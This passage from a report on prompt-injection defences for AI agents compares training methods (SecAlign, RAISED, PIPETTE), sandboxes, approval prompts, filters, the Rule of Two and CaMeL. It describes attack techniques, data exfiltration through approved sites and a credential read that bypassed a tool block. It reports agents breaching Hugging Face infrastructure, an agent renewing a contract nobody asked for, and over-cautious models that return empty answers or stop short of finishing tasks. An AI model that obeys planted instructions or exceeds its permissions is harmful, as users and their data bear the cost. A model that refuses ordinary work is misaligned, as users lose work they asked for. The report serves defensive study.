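Guo and colleagues also had to train the model not to be too cautious. Some of their training examples were requests that looked forbidden but were allowed, such as a request for a password that the system message described as not confidential. A version trained without these examples resisted attacks a little better (95.7% versus 94.1%), but its helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations was lower (61.3% versus 77.3%).

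The training exercises don't have to resemble real work. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,544 puzzles in which two messages each tell the model to process the other. For example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The correct answer is the user's entire message, including the request, inside tags. The model thus learns to follow the higher-ranked message and treat the lower-ranked one as text to process.

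The researchers measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without it. On realistic tasks unlike the puzzles, training raised this share by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance on ordinary tasks changed by less than two points. Nobody adapted the attacks to the trained models, so it is unknown how well the models would resist a persistent attacker.

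Three or four levels may be too few for an agent that takes messages from many sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels, with heavier penalties for more serious violations. The hierarchy also needs to rank messages from other agents. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules.

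A ranking also works only if the harness labels each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that a model trained on the hierarchy gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. Such training therefore can't help against the planted AGENTS.md file, which the harness mislabels, and may make the model more likely to obey it.

### One training pair, step by step

StruQ, the 2024 defence that marks data with special tokens, trained models only towards the good response. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought this was why it failed against unfamiliar attacks, and trained models away from the bad response as well. A later version of the method, from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, builds each training pair like this:

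1. Take an ordinary exercise. The instruction is to give a recipe for a dish, and the data is the word "omelette".
2. Take a question from another exercise, here one about the origins of yoga, and insert it into the data next to "omelette".
3. Give the original model the recipe exercise without the yoga question, and save its recipe as the preferred response.
4. Give the same model the yoga question alone, and save its answer as the rejected response.
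5. Give the model in training the mixed input, and adjust it so that the recipe becomes more likely and the answer about yoga less likely.

Nothing in the pair is harmful, and no human has to judge the responses. The yoga question would be fine if the user asked it, and the model should ignore it only because it is in the data.

The last step uses a method called direct preference optimisation. Let P be the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, and P₀ the probability that the original model gave it. For each pair, the training program computes a margin

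m = β × [ln(P(recipe) / P₀(recipe)) − ln(P(yoga) / P₀(yoga))]

and adjusts the model to reduce the loss, ln(1 + e^−m). The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the original. At the start P equals P₀, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the recipe ten times as likely and the yoga answer a tenth as likely would raise m to 0.46 and cut the loss to 0.49.

In the 2024 tests, hand-written attacks on SecAlign models never succeeded. Software-optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases, under a quarter of their success rate against StruQ. The models seemed about as useful as before the training.

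### Safe because it did nothing

That last finding didn't hold up on agents. When Chen and colleagues applied the original SecAlign method to Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 59.8% to 6.2%. The attacks may have failed because the agent could no longer complete most tasks of any kind.

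The researchers traced much of the damage to the position of the stray question in SecAlign's training pairs. It always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's request. One model trained this way returned an empty answer when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the stray questions at the beginning instead. It also takes its example responses from the model itself, as in the recipe exercise, whereas SecAlign used responses from an older model. With both changes, Llama completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. The improvement over the untrained model appeared only in Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers can't fully explain it. The three other models they tested on AgentDojo lost one or two points.

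The training also made Llama better at handling instructions as text. The trained model succeeded 78.9% of the time when asked to reword a command without carrying it out, compared with 19.8% for the original. But an attack optimised by software still succeeded in 47% of cases on a simpler benchmark, and Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection remains unsolved. Their method is meant only for attacks on an honest user, and they don't expect it to stop jailbreaks.

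*SecOPD* (2026) describes a training method that gives the model feedback on each token instead of on whole responses. It reports that PISmith, an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded against Qwen3.6 27B 94.0% of the time with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% of the time with SecOPD. The success rate depends on the attacker, however. He and colleagues ran a different search program on their 40 AgentDojo tasks, and it hijacked the SecOPD model on 12 of them.

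#### Stopping one step short

Some over-cautious models fail less visibly than the one that returned an empty answer. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user had told to change a password without further help. This required a verification code that the agent could get with its tools. The original model fetched the code and finished the job, but a model trained against injections stopped and asked the user for the code.

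Dhouib and colleagues suspect that the training often penalises the model for following directions in a tool's output but seldom rewards it for following legitimate ones. A model can then do well in training by never acting on what a tool returns. That is a serious handicap for an agent, since websites and error messages routinely contain instructions for what to do next.

RAISED, published in October 2026, first has the model write its own practice tasks, many of which require following legitimate directions from a tool. The researchers record how the model solves them. In a separate role, the same model writes injections to insert into the tools' replies. The researchers then train a copy of the model to behave, with the injection present, as the original did without it, a method they call self-distillation.

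Training teaches the copy to match the original's probabilities for each next token, not just its final answer. It measures the mismatch as Σ q ln(q/p), where q is the original's probability for a token and p is the copy's. Suppose the original, given clean text, assigns 90% to "search" and 10% to "send", and the injection leads the copy to assign 50% to each. The mismatch is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and training pushes it towards zero. Training therefore penalises the copy even when the injection only partly persuades it. Training also includes clean text, which keeps the copy close to the original in ordinary use.

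On Gemma 4 12B, Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with SecAlign++, their name for the Meta-SecAlign method:

| Gemma 4 12B | Original | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 74.8% | 80.5% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |

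The two methods stop about the same number of attacks, but they differ in how much work the agent gets done. The difference is largest on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside content often contains instructions that the agent should follow. Longer training could have helped SecAlign++ block more attacks, but it would have further reduced the model's usefulness.

All the attacks in these tests came from fixed lists, which is a limitation because trained defences tend to get similar results on such lists. On Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against both Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE, but a program that revised its attacks hijacked the Meta-SecAlign model on five tasks out of 40 and the PIPETTE model on one. RAISED may do as well as PIPETTE against such a program, but nobody has published that test. RAISED also copies the original model's tendencies, including the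 bad ones.

### More attacks, weaker defence

Large developers train their agents on attacks found by automated attackers, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. When Claude Opus 4.5 launched, an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, compared with 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to this training.

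In November 2026, He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH published a test of the plausible assumption that an attacker which finds more successful attacks yields a better-trained model. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models on 560 practice tasks and saved every attack that worked. On Qwen3 4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two attackers performed almost equally well.

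The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of recorded good responses. They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training, two of which revised their text over about 250 attempts. The table shows the share of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column covers a third collection, from the researchers' own attacker.

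| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but two of those three differences amount to only one or two tasks out of 40. Only the gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is large, at 19 tasks against 11, and chance could account for part of it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3 4B. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots, not typical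 use. The experiment does show fairly well that a much larger collection of attacks need not provide any extra protection.

#### Thousands of copies

He and colleagues think the collections were repetitive. Once an automated attacker finds a technique that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by using the same technique everywhere. Both attackers have checks meant to force variety, but these measure wording or how unpredictable the text is. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the attacker could satisfy their checks by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on such a collection learns to resist a few techniques very thoroughly.

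To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. A language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. On Qwen3 4B, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early. Nobody has checked these scores against human judgement.

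PIPETTE's remedy is to reward its attacker for novelty. If E is the degree to which known techniques explain an attack, a successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − E and a failed one earns nothing. A reworded copy with an E of 0.9 gets 0.1, while a new technique with an E of 0.2 gets 0.8. The researchers update the list of known techniques regularly, so the bonus for a new technique soon shrinks. On Qwen3 4B, the final list explained the outside attacks about three times as well as RL-Hammer's, scoring around 0.6.

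PIPETTE's attacker also collected the most attacks of the three, 8,299 on Qwen3 4B, and its collection gave the best defence in all four set-ups. Size was evidently not the problem, and repetition is the most likely explanation, though He and colleagues don't claim it is the only one.

#### Keeping the agent useful

Retraining on attacks can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. The original Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody attacked it. After retraining on the two older collections, it completed 26% to 30% with reinforcement learning and only 15% to 16% with imitation. The better results for imitation in the table of attacks may be partly because its agents did less.

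He and colleagues attribute part of the loss to crude feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole task, so an agent that ignores the injection but quits early gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE also scores each token. During training the researchers know which text is the injection, so they can compute how likely a token would be if the model had been told to ignore that text, and how likely if told to obey it. A token with a probability of 20% in the first case and 5% in the second scores ln(20/5), or about 1.4, and training makes it more likely. Tokens that serve the attacker score below zero.

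With this method, Qwen3 4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it had managed before any retraining, and Llama 41.24%. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on both. The stronger of the two programs that revised their attacks got these results on the 40 tasks:

| Model | Before retraining | With an earlier defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
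| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

These are among the best published results for training alone, but the attackers were fairly weak. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the revised attacks, and it had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. Other trained defences also had low attack success rates until someone attacked them with more effort. The researchers ran only one round of attack and retraining, so they would have missed any weakness that the retraining introduced. The training also reduced the share of tasks that Qwen3.6 27B completed under this attack from 97.5% to 90%.

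### Reasoning before acting

PIPETTE also trains the model to make two checks in its written reasoning before each action. The model first examines the latest tool output for any attempt to redirect it, then checks whether its planned action serves something the user requested. Tool output may supply facts for the user's goal but not add a new goal.

He and colleagues measured what the checks contribute on Qwen3 4B, using an attack that forges the markers of a conversation. Reinforcement learning without the checks cut the attack's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, and adding them cut it to 2.4%. The checks improved usefulness far more, raising the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%, presumably because a model that has identified the injected sentence can keep using the rest of the page. The checks may not account for all of the difference, because the version with them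 had also trained on some of AgentDojo's simpler attacks. Depending on the type of task, the final model used between 28% fewer and 16% more tokens than the original.

The second check should work well against the resignation letter that OpenAI's attacker got Atlas to send, since the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. It won't stop a fake invoice when the user has asked the agent to pay the month's bills, because the false account number is the kind of fact that a tool may supply. The other methods have the same weakness, because their training examples are mostly stray instructions. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that leading defences stop injected instructions much better than injected data.

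An attacker can also imitate a model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake planted text for their own conclusions, and an obvious text to plant would be a forged note that both checks have passed.

### Why refusing harmful requests is not enough

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples paired with refusals. This works best against jailbreaks, because the model can refuse the whole request and nothing of value is lost.

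Injected instructions often call for actions that no safety rule forbids. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, one attacker's goal was to have an urgent email marked as read. Users routinely ask assistants to do this, and it was harmful only because this user hadn't. A model that checks only whether marking an email as read is dangerous will correctly find that it isn't, and will mark the email.

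Chen and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo, but 52.6% of the time on SEP, a benchmark of plain instruction-following in which the model takes no actions. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3% and 74.6%. One would expect this gap if the models had learned to spot dangerous actions more than unauthorised ones. But the benchmarks differ in other ways, and the companies haven't published enough about their training to settle the cause.

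Refusal is also the wrong response to most injections. As He and colleagues point out, an agent under attack has to ignore the planted text and still use the rest of the page to finish the user's task. A mail assistant that stopped working whenever a message looked suspicious would be safe from hijacking, but anyone could disable it by sending a suspicious email.

Refusal training helps when the attacker wants something plainly harmful, such as malware, regardless of who seems to be asking. It also covers jailbreaks, which SecAlign leaves out. The hierarchy overlaps somewhat with refusal training. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, their trained model produced unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original. The model refused because the user's request broke a higher-ranked rule, so this protection depends on someone having written that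 rule.

### Attacks on the machine

None of this training has any effect at the moment when an attacker exploits a flaw in the software, as in the Langflow attacks.

A careful model might still help beforehand by declining to run suspicious code. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a user asked for an analysis of a code repository whose README file included an instruction to run an installation command. The original Qwen3.5 9B tried to run it. After training on the puzzles, the model summarised the repository and asked the user before running anything. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the trained model is this careful. It also involves an attack that needs the model's help, like Friendly Fire, rather than one in which the harness runs the code by itself.

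There is less evidence that training makes models report the injections they find. Anthropic rewards Claude for identifying injections, and the Claude model that found planted instructions in a project's CLAUDE.md file told its user about them. But the studies of SecAlign, RAISED and PIPETTE count attacks resisted and tasks completed. An agent that quietly ignored an injection would score as well as one that warned its user, even though the warning could protect others who read the same page.

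It is an open question whether such training leads models to write safer software. Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED on two programming benchmarks and found that Gemma solved as many problems as before on one of them, HumanEval. HumanEval checks whether a program gives the right output, so a program that lacks a login check could pass. The injection training also gives a model no practice in noticing that the check is missing.

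## What limits outside the model can and cannot prevent

A persuaded model does little damage if the software around it won't carry out its requests. Developers can patch that software, confine it, limit its permissions, require a person's approval before it acts, filter what goes in and out, or set the agent's plan before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. Most of these methods come from ordinary computer security, so some also work against attacks on the machine.

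### Patches and proofs

Patches can reduce the harm from persuasion as well as remove software flaws. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers showed that attackers could steal data by prompt injection. Vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The models were still as easy to fool, but attackers could no longer get the data. People who combine tools from several suppliers can't count on such fixes, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

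Patching usually starts after someone has found a flaw. Formal verification is meant to rule flaws out in advance, with a computer-checked proof that a program has some property for every input. It used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

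The proofs build on fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these tests that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. Such a proof rules out buffer overflows, among other flaws.

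The guarantee holds for those entry points, in a model of one type of processor running Linux, so it doesn't cover a product that calls the library in some other way. The bigger limitation for agents is that a program can be insecure without ever crashing. Langflow's servers lacked a login check, MCP Inspector accepted commands from anyone, and Claude Code acted before the user had answered. None of these was a memory error. Someone could in principle prove that Langflow never runs a stranger's code, but they would first have to write that requirement down, and developers who had thought of it would probably have added the login check. A proof also doesn't prevent persuasion, because a mail program that provably never crashes will still send whatever a persuaded model tells it to.

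### Sandboxes and permissions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Useful agents therefore tend to run in sandboxes that allow some outside access, which an agent can use if an attacker persuades it to.

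Willison has collected several examples. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that planted text could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, leak a user's files even though it could contact only approved sites. Anthropic's own service was one of those sites, and the agent uploaded the files to the attacker's account there. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar flaw in 2025 because its approved list included a site where anyone can collect incoming data. Antigravity also blocked its file-reading tools from opening a file of login credentials, but the model read the file through the command line.

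In these cases the agent misused access that somebody had deliberately given it. Restricting that access helps. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests. A planted instruction can still distort an answer, but it has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that it removes some functionality. Willison likes the design, but takes its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

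Least privilege applies the same idea to logins and tools. This is hard because permission to use a tool covers more than the task requires. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an invoice-processing agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials tied to one task and a separate approval step for any new commitment.

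OpenAI also warns against protecting only the last step. An agent that drafts replies to customers may need approval to send them, but by then it has read sensitive records and may be able to disclose them some other way. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. This suits one-off jobs better than recurring ones, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

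### Asking a person

Many agents ask the user before they do anything risky, and users nearly always approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic commissioned a study of how people respond to a harmful one. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without knowing what the study measured, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command.

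Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The real refusal rate may be higher, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at stake. The decline over a session still looks like fatigue.

Users do scrutinise some questions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They presumably reject many of those plans over quality rather than safety, but asking a few questions about large decisions may well protect people better than asking hundreds about single commands.

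### Filters

An input filter screens text before the agent reads it. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Anthropic's probes add a warning to a suspicious tool result instead of blocking it, so the agent can still use the rest of the page.

A filter on output judges what the agent is about to do. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, sends risky actions to a second model. That model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and then reasons carefully about anything it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' replies, through which a stranger's text could reach it directly, or the agent's explanations, which a persuaded agent could use to argue for an action.

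In Anthropic's early tests, the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

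Another test gives only weak evidence that filters stop injections, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without one. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model. A comparable check in Codex provides better evidence, since it cut the success rate per attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

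Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but doubts it can stop every injection. A malicious project could list a harmful package among its ordinary set-up steps, and installing it would look like part of the job the user requested. AI Now's Friendly Fire demonstration, which relied on agents approving their own commands, exploited much the same problem.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

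Willison advises assuming that an injection will sometimes succeed and making sure the attacker gains nothing when it does. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the instructions, the private data is what gets stolen and the outside communication gets it out. Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to remove.

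Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it covers deleting a file as well as leaking one. In Meta's example, an email assistant could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders (B and C), working in a test environment with no real data (A and C), or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). An agent may also change its configuration partway through a task. For example, it could research something on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

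If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent, which brings back the problem of tired approvers. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that background tasks fit the rule badly. An agent with only properties A and B complies with the rule but can still put a stranger's falsehood into a summary. The first option can also fail, because a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's email.

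### Fixing the plan first

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They ask instead what a more limited agent could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this:

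| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | The agent can't use anything it looks up |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Planted text can change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious file can pass itself off as an invoice |
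| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | The reading model can return a false value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Planted text can change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before composing the reply | It covers only some attacks by the user |

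How much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on its job. For a coding agent that must read documentation from an untrusted source, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert the documentation into a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent then loses all the explanations and examples, which a programmer would miss badly. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a post named after the paper, wonders whether even a 30-character name could be misleading.

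### CaMeL, one request at a time

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute design. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with a harmless request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has another model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
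2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source, which makes it untrusted.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and tags it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy for the mail tool. If Bob's address is one that the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

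Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The planning model never receives it. The quarantined model may well be misled by it but can't forward anything, and the program has no such step. The attacker's best remaining option is to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier dual-LLM design would have sent the message there, because it separated the two models but didn't track where values came from. CaMeL does track this, so it asks the user before sending the message.

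This works much like a parameterised database query. The program exists before the untrusted text arrives, so the text can supply values to the program but can't add instructions to it. The attacker would gain no new actions even if the quarantined model were easier to fool.

CaMeL's developers wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that their approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises those tests as showing that CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness.

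#### Agents that instruct other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a co-worker a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database, the coordinator had them summarised, and a third agent sent the message. All three ran CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database survived into the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planning model wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

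The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request to another agent into instructions for that agent's planning model and data that the planning model never receives. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested both versions on AgentDojo's tasks, divided among several agents. The table gives the share of 949 attacked tasks per model in which the attacker succeeded:

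| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made the most difference to the models that were easiest to persuade. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so these results show the effect of separating planning from reading but don't test the check on Bob's address.

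On a benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers had to add the exact format of each output to the tool descriptions.

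#### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, which can be late in a job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. An agent might analyse an alert at length, then fail when it tries to disconnect the computer because it has no approval. Some rules also apply to the whole job, such as one that every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated, and a check on a single call can't express them naturally.

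CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries again. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

#### What CaMeL can't plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever the latest email from the boss requires. The planning model can't write the program, because the steps are in the email and it isn't allowed to read the email. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* calls this the "data requires action" failure. A plan can let untrusted data determine which branch runs, but someone has to foresee every branch, which is rarely possible when debugging a program or following an unfamiliar website's instructions.

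False facts, such as the account number on a fake invoice, also remain a problem. CaMeL can flag the number as untrusted and ask the user, who may have no better way to check it. Its developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who are asked too many questions start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that he could manage such policies reliably.

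### Staying out, or adding layers

The AI Now Institute opposes any use of agents in sensitive settings, including cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It also warns against agents that only produce text, if that text feeds an automated system or informs a safety-critical decision. This warning covers a case the Rule of Two misses, because an agent with no dangerous tools can still mislead someone who acts on its answer.

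CaMeL's planning model never has to tell untrusted data from safe instructions, so even if AI Now is right that models can't do this, that alone doesn't justify avoiding agents. But CaMeL is badly suited to much of the work a cyber defender would want done, such as investigating unfamiliar code, where each step depends on the result of the last. For that work, an organisation has to accept some risk or do without the agent.

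The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should combine fixed limits with detection, because fixed limits alone may make an agent too restricted to be useful and detection alone is too unreliable. With both in place, a tight sandbox contains an injection that the detection filter has missed.

Layers add the most when they fail for different reasons, but in Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode and the testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had refused those 116 as often as they refused the ones auto mode blocked, the share would have reached about 90.5%. A sandbox would probably make a better second layer, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising that a command is dangerous.

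### The interventions compared

The table covers these limits and the training methods described earlier. Against a mixed attack, an entry in either column can help.

| Intervention | Attack on the machine | Persuading the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Helps: removes the flaw wherever someone installs the patch | Helps in part: can close the route by which data leaves |
| Machine-checked proofs | Helps in part: exclude crashes and memory errors, but not missing checks | No effect: the software works as intended |
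| Sandbox | Helps in part: only if the faulty program runs inside it | Helps in part: the agent can misuse access it was given |
| Least privilege | Helps in part: leaves less to steal | Helps in part: leaves fewer harmful actions available |
| Human approval | No effect: the exploit doesn't wait for an answer | Helps in part: people approve almost everything |
| Filters on the model's input and actions | No effect: the exploit bypasses the model | Helps in part: some attacks look like normal work |
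| Rule of Two | Helps in part: only if it keeps private data off the machine | Helps in part: blocks theft, but not false answers |
| CaMeL and similar designs | No effect: they rely on sound software | Helps: planted text can't add actions, though it can supply false values |
| Training against injections | No effect: the model makes no decision | Helps in part: adaptive attackers still get through |
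| Training to refuse harmful requests | No effect: the model makes no decision | Helps in part: stops plainly harmful requests, but not ordinary ones from a stranger |
| Keeping agents out of sensitive settings | Helps: a compromised agent reaches nothing critical | Helps: a persuaded agent reaches nothing critical |
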